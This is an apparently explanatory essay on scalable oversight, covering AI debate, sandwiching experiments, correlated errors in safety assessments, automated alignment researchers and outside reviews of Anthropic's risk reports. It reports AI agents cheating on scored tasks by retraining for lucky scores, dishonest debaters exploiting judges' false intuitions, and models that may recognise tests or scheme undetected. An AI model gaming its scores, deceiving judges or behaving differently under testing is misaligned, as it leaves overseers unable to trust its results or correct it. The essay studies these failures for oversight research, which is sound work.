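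Suppose 100 people judge the ending, and half of them call it unprepared. Of those 50, 30 missed the boatman's line, and 20 noticed it but found it too faint. Debate can show the 30 what they missed, which could raise approval from 50 to 80 per cent. The other 20 haven't made a mistake that debate could correct. If Alice wins some of them over with an eloquent speech about surprise, approval rises further, but the verdict is no more accurate.

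The trials with hidden stories avoided this problem by counting the question writer's answer as correct. Michael and colleagues note that when a question was ambiguous, the debate became an argument about what the writer had in mind. In a debate about the quality of fiction, the models would similarly learn to argue about what the judge likes. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that debaters need to know a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that no single debater can serve people whose values differ. Some theory leaves out such questions. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove limits on how often a person who questions a model will accept a false claim, but only for claims that are definitely true or false.

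Developers could therefore end the debate after the third point. The judge would report that one line prepares readers for the ending and that about a third of them notice it, and a panel chosen for its taste would decide how much that matters. Developers could also fix the standard in advance, for example by requiring that half of readers see the ending coming, but a policy trained on such a rubric would learn to write obvious hints.

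### Persuasion and shared mistakes

Even on questions of fact, a debater may win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong. In 29 per cent of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 46 per cent the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The percentages overlap because a debate could have several faults. More careful judges and better debaters could reduce the last two kinds of error, but stronger debaters may also get better at finding false intuitions to exploit, especially if training rewards them for it.

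When most judges share a mistake, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. If 70 per cent of reviewers are wrong, the majority on a 25-person panel is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and suggesting that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

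Their own experiments give this idea some support. When seven judges based on a mix of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Seven copies of one model did not improve. But the researchers had assigned each judge a starting belief, and nearly half of every panel started with the right one. If almost all the jurors shared a mistake, few would be left to correct it.

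In May 2025 Irving proposed looking for debate protocols that detect when human judgement is no longer reliable. He assumes that people are right most of the time about familiar kinds of questions. If a debate leads the judge to questions that differ too much from these, the protocol should report uncertainty instead of giving a verdict. He compares this with Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show before anyone had a better theory. A debate might similarly establish that a question lies outside the range where a theory has worked, even if people couldn't follow the theory that would answer it.

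Irving also suggests turning parts of a subject into code or formal proofs. People would use their reliable judgements to check a specification, and the next stage of the debate could then rely on that specification for more of its steps. This could help with the statistics in a safety assessment. It is harder to apply to philosophical questions, where formal theories that looked convincing have often failed on closer examination. Irving accepts that these questions may be difficult to formalise.

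These proposals could turn some wrong verdicts into admissions of uncertainty, but they don't help when people are wrong about familiar questions. Nineteenth-century physicists considered the aether an ordinary part of physics, so a protocol that checked for unfamiliar questions might not have flagged it. A developer whose system often reports uncertainty may also be at a disadvantage against one whose system always gives a verdict. Safety assessments are likely to raise unfamiliar questions with each new kind of AI system, so a cautious protocol might give no verdict just when a developer has to decide whether to release the system.

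## Testing oversight where the right answer is unknown

People most need scalable oversight for tasks whose results nobody can grade, but then nobody can check whether the oversight worked either. If a debate's judge decides that a new AI system has no hidden objective, researchers have no known answer to check that verdict against. They therefore test oversight methods on tasks where someone does know the answer, and then have to argue that the results also apply to tasks where nobody does.

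### The first sandwiching experiment

Cotra's proposal to have novices supervise a model and experts grade the result went untested for more than a year. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) then tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. The MMLU questions come mostly from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The QuALITY questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, too long for participants to read in the five minutes they had per question. Participants could question an Anthropic chatbot in any way they liked but could not retrain it.

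| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either people or the model alone. They closed 55 per cent of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63 per cent on QuALITY. They closed less of the gap between the model's best score on its own and the experts' score, about 40 per cent on MMLU and about 37 per cent on QuALITY.

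Participants learned to ask the model for quotations they could look up. On the exam questions, they also restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They found the model more useful for facts than for interpretation. When asked about a story's message, it was more likely to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text.

The model also made people more confident, sometimes more than was justified. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. This overconfidence is a worse sign for real oversight than the average scores, because a supervisor without an answer key has little to rely on except confidence.

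In the full design, the novices keep working until they are convinced that the model is reliable, and the experts check only after that. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question, so the experiment didn't test whether novices can tell when to stop. They also excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing too well alone (84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY). That left four people per group and made it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails. The model is now very old, and exam questions resemble models' training material, unlike the new problems for which people will most need oversight.

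### What can stand in for the missing answer

Sandwiching shows whether a method helps people who lack knowledge that others have, such as a novice who can't answer a medical question. The physicists who believed in the aether were in a different position, because no colleague knew enough to correct them. To imitate their situation, researchers need judges who are confidently wrong. The debate trial with COVID-19 sceptics came close, but debate's advantage over consultancy in that trial was small enough to be due to chance.

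Most sandwiching tasks also involve a model that is trying to help. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate is a harder test, because it gives even a well-behaved model a reason to argue for a wrong answer. Debate still doesn't test oversight of a model that chooses for itself when to mislead.

Finished research that a model hasn't read about provides another kind of answer key. Even experts didn't know how the research would turn out when it began, which is closer to the situation in a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and draft documents from part of a project and comparing how well the agents and human researchers continue it. Older models would have more unread projects to work on, but they are also weaker.

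The main practical difficulty is the small number of projects. If a new oversight method raised correct verdicts from 12 to 15 out of 20, the difference would be about one standard deviation, so chance could easily explain it.

A strong model can also take the expert's place, as Claude Opus did in Ye and Benton's experiments. This makes it practical to collect thousands of grades, so researchers can test a complete training run instead of single verdicts. They can also vary how much weaker the supervisor is than the policy, as in studies of weak-to-strong generalisation, and see whether a method gets worse as the gap widens. A method that fails when the gap is small is unlikely to work when it is large. But the model standing in for the expert may be wrong.

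None of these tests involves a model that is better than every available grader. Researchers can extend a trend from weaker models, but the trend may not continue if more capable models fail in new ways. One reason to expect this, given by Bowkis and colleagues, is that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down their intentions while reasoning, or deceive people in obvious ways. A method that relies on such signs could pass every test now and still fail on a model that doesn't produce them.

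### Mistakes that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Their argument doesn't need any of the research agents to be scheming:

1. Nobody can safely observe how a new agent would behave in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply.
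2. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, so some errors pass review.
3. Training on reviewers' approval teaches agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss.
4. In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures expose the remaining errors. In this case, the failure that exposes an error could be a catastrophe.
5. Developers could therefore release a dangerous system because of research that looks convincing, although nobody set out to deceive them.

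Review can leave behind mostly subtle errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. A body of research contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, which leaves 8 obvious and 18 subtle. This first review finds 74 errors, but a second by equally skilled people would find only about 9 of the remaining 26. Developers might wrongly take the drop as evidence that the research is now sound.

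Reviewers may also find agents' errors less familiar than human ones. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents also produce more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

These concerns are not based on measurements. Review removed most of the errors in the example, and human research goes through review too. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than human research. To get some evidence, they propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which known types of error get past reviewers, but it would not test for types that nobody has thought to plant.

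### Ten studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if researchers honestly report the uncertainty in each study. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all wrong.

If each study has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

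0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten are right or wrong according to a single assumption, the chance is one in five. Partial dependence is enough to cause most of the damage. The middle row below assumes a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case every study fails, with the rest of each study's 20 per cent coming from independent errors.

| What the ten studies share | Chance that all ten are wrong |
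|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 10 million |
| An assumption with a 5 per cent chance of being false | About 1 in 20 |
| An assumption that accounts for every error | 1 in 5 |

In the middle case, anyone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500,000. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would leave the risk at 1 in 20, while one equally reliable study that didn't depend on it would lower the risk to about 1 in 100. Asking agents for more research of the same sort is therefore a poor way to become more certain.

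Some of these dependencies are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internal workings. Others come from agents that share weights and training data, or from reviewers who share a bias. Checking the papers two at a time can also miss a dependency. If three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd, any two will look independent. But all three will be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

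Dependencies between studies can also appear suddenly. Many studies may assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learned to do so, all of those studies would stop being good evidence at once.

### Trouble for decomposition and debate

Splitting the assessment into parts doesn't remove this difficulty. A reviewer could correctly give each of the ten studies a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and still not know whether the whole assessment has a one-in-five or a one-in-ten-million chance of failure. That depends on how the studies relate to one another, which isn't a property of any single study.

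Some parts also remain matters of judgement. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how far results from a small model with a deliberately trained fault apply to a much more capable one. Decomposition still helps if such questions are easier than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question whether they usually are.

The original version of debate settles a long argument by checking one disputed step. That suits a chain of deductions, where a false conclusion means that some step is false. But an assessment based on ten uncertain studies can be wrong even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly, so the critic may have no false study to point to. The critic can attack the claim that the studies are independent, but only after noticing what they share. Prover-estimator debate also asks one model how the subclaims depend on one another, but the final human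 verdict concerns a single subclaim and may not expose an assumption that both models overlooked.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several lines of work, including having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what was learned from it. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and the score would be the accuracy of its predictions. If the original research shared a false assumption, new studies that allowed perfect predictions would reproduce the mistake. But people could examine the few new studies closely, which would make the assumption easier to notice.

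They also suggest testing agents on groups of related events whose outcomes researchers can check. For example, an agent could estimate the chance that several companies will all miss their sales targets in the same quarter. This would test whether agents can combine dependent evidence, although business forecasts may be a poor guide to judgements about AI systems. Engineers who write safety cases can also use Bayesian belief networks, which map how conclusions depend on one another and attach probabilities to the links. These networks account only for the dependencies people put into them, so they will still leave out any assumption nobody has noticed.

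### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Agents can already do useful alignment research when a program or another model can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models. The faults included flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

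Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them.

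For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered because the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised only one.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these faults each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the results as evidence that agents can find many promising methods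 for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

The monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had retrained the same model to get a lucky score, as agents also did in Epoch's post-training test. None of the reported winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The check for side effects was also weak. The winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores on all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. They passed because the test was too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Claude models proposed the methods, watched for cheating, and conducted and judged the final behavioural audit. A shared blind spot could affect all these stages, although some benchmarks score answers by fixed rules and so give partly independent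 evidence.

Another experiment resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on the behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising its results on the same type of audit. Opus 4.8 is also only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 in general ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger successor.

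Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, to tell whether a fix worked. They say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A new or rare fault may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to optimise. Other faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each measurement slow.

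An earlier Anthropic study, in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This is compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty is one of the judgements they consider hardest to supervise. Agents can make rapid progress once people have made that decision correctly.

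### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies already publish safety assessments that depend on such judgements. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that serious and widespread undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this claim, but from each one it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the actual training process and an assessment of the finished models.

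The more independent the four arguments are, the more strongly they support the claim. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all four would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But one limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, both the good record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could be misleading for the same reason.

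In October, METR reviewed this part of the report, working only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

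So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the support for it. Their own reason for accepting it will also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, so censorship doesn't explain the reviewers' doubts. Limited access may explain some of them, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight.

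METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that access didn't settle the question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Readers outside the two organisations have less evidence to judge from, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

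With the same access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Models had reached the top of the available tests, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Colleagues who use the same models and discuss them at work are unlikely to judge them independently.

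### How long better graders will help

Paul Christiano helped to propose both debate and iterated amplification. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gave his November 2026 interview as a private citizen. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, he expects that building better graders and correcting the flaws that models exploit will help for a limited time, the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

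That is one experienced researcher's forecast, not an experimental result, but it fits the evidence from testing, which covers models that people or stronger models can still grade. In the interview, Christiano also says that risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Patel says the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, possibly when their graders were no longer good enough to check it.
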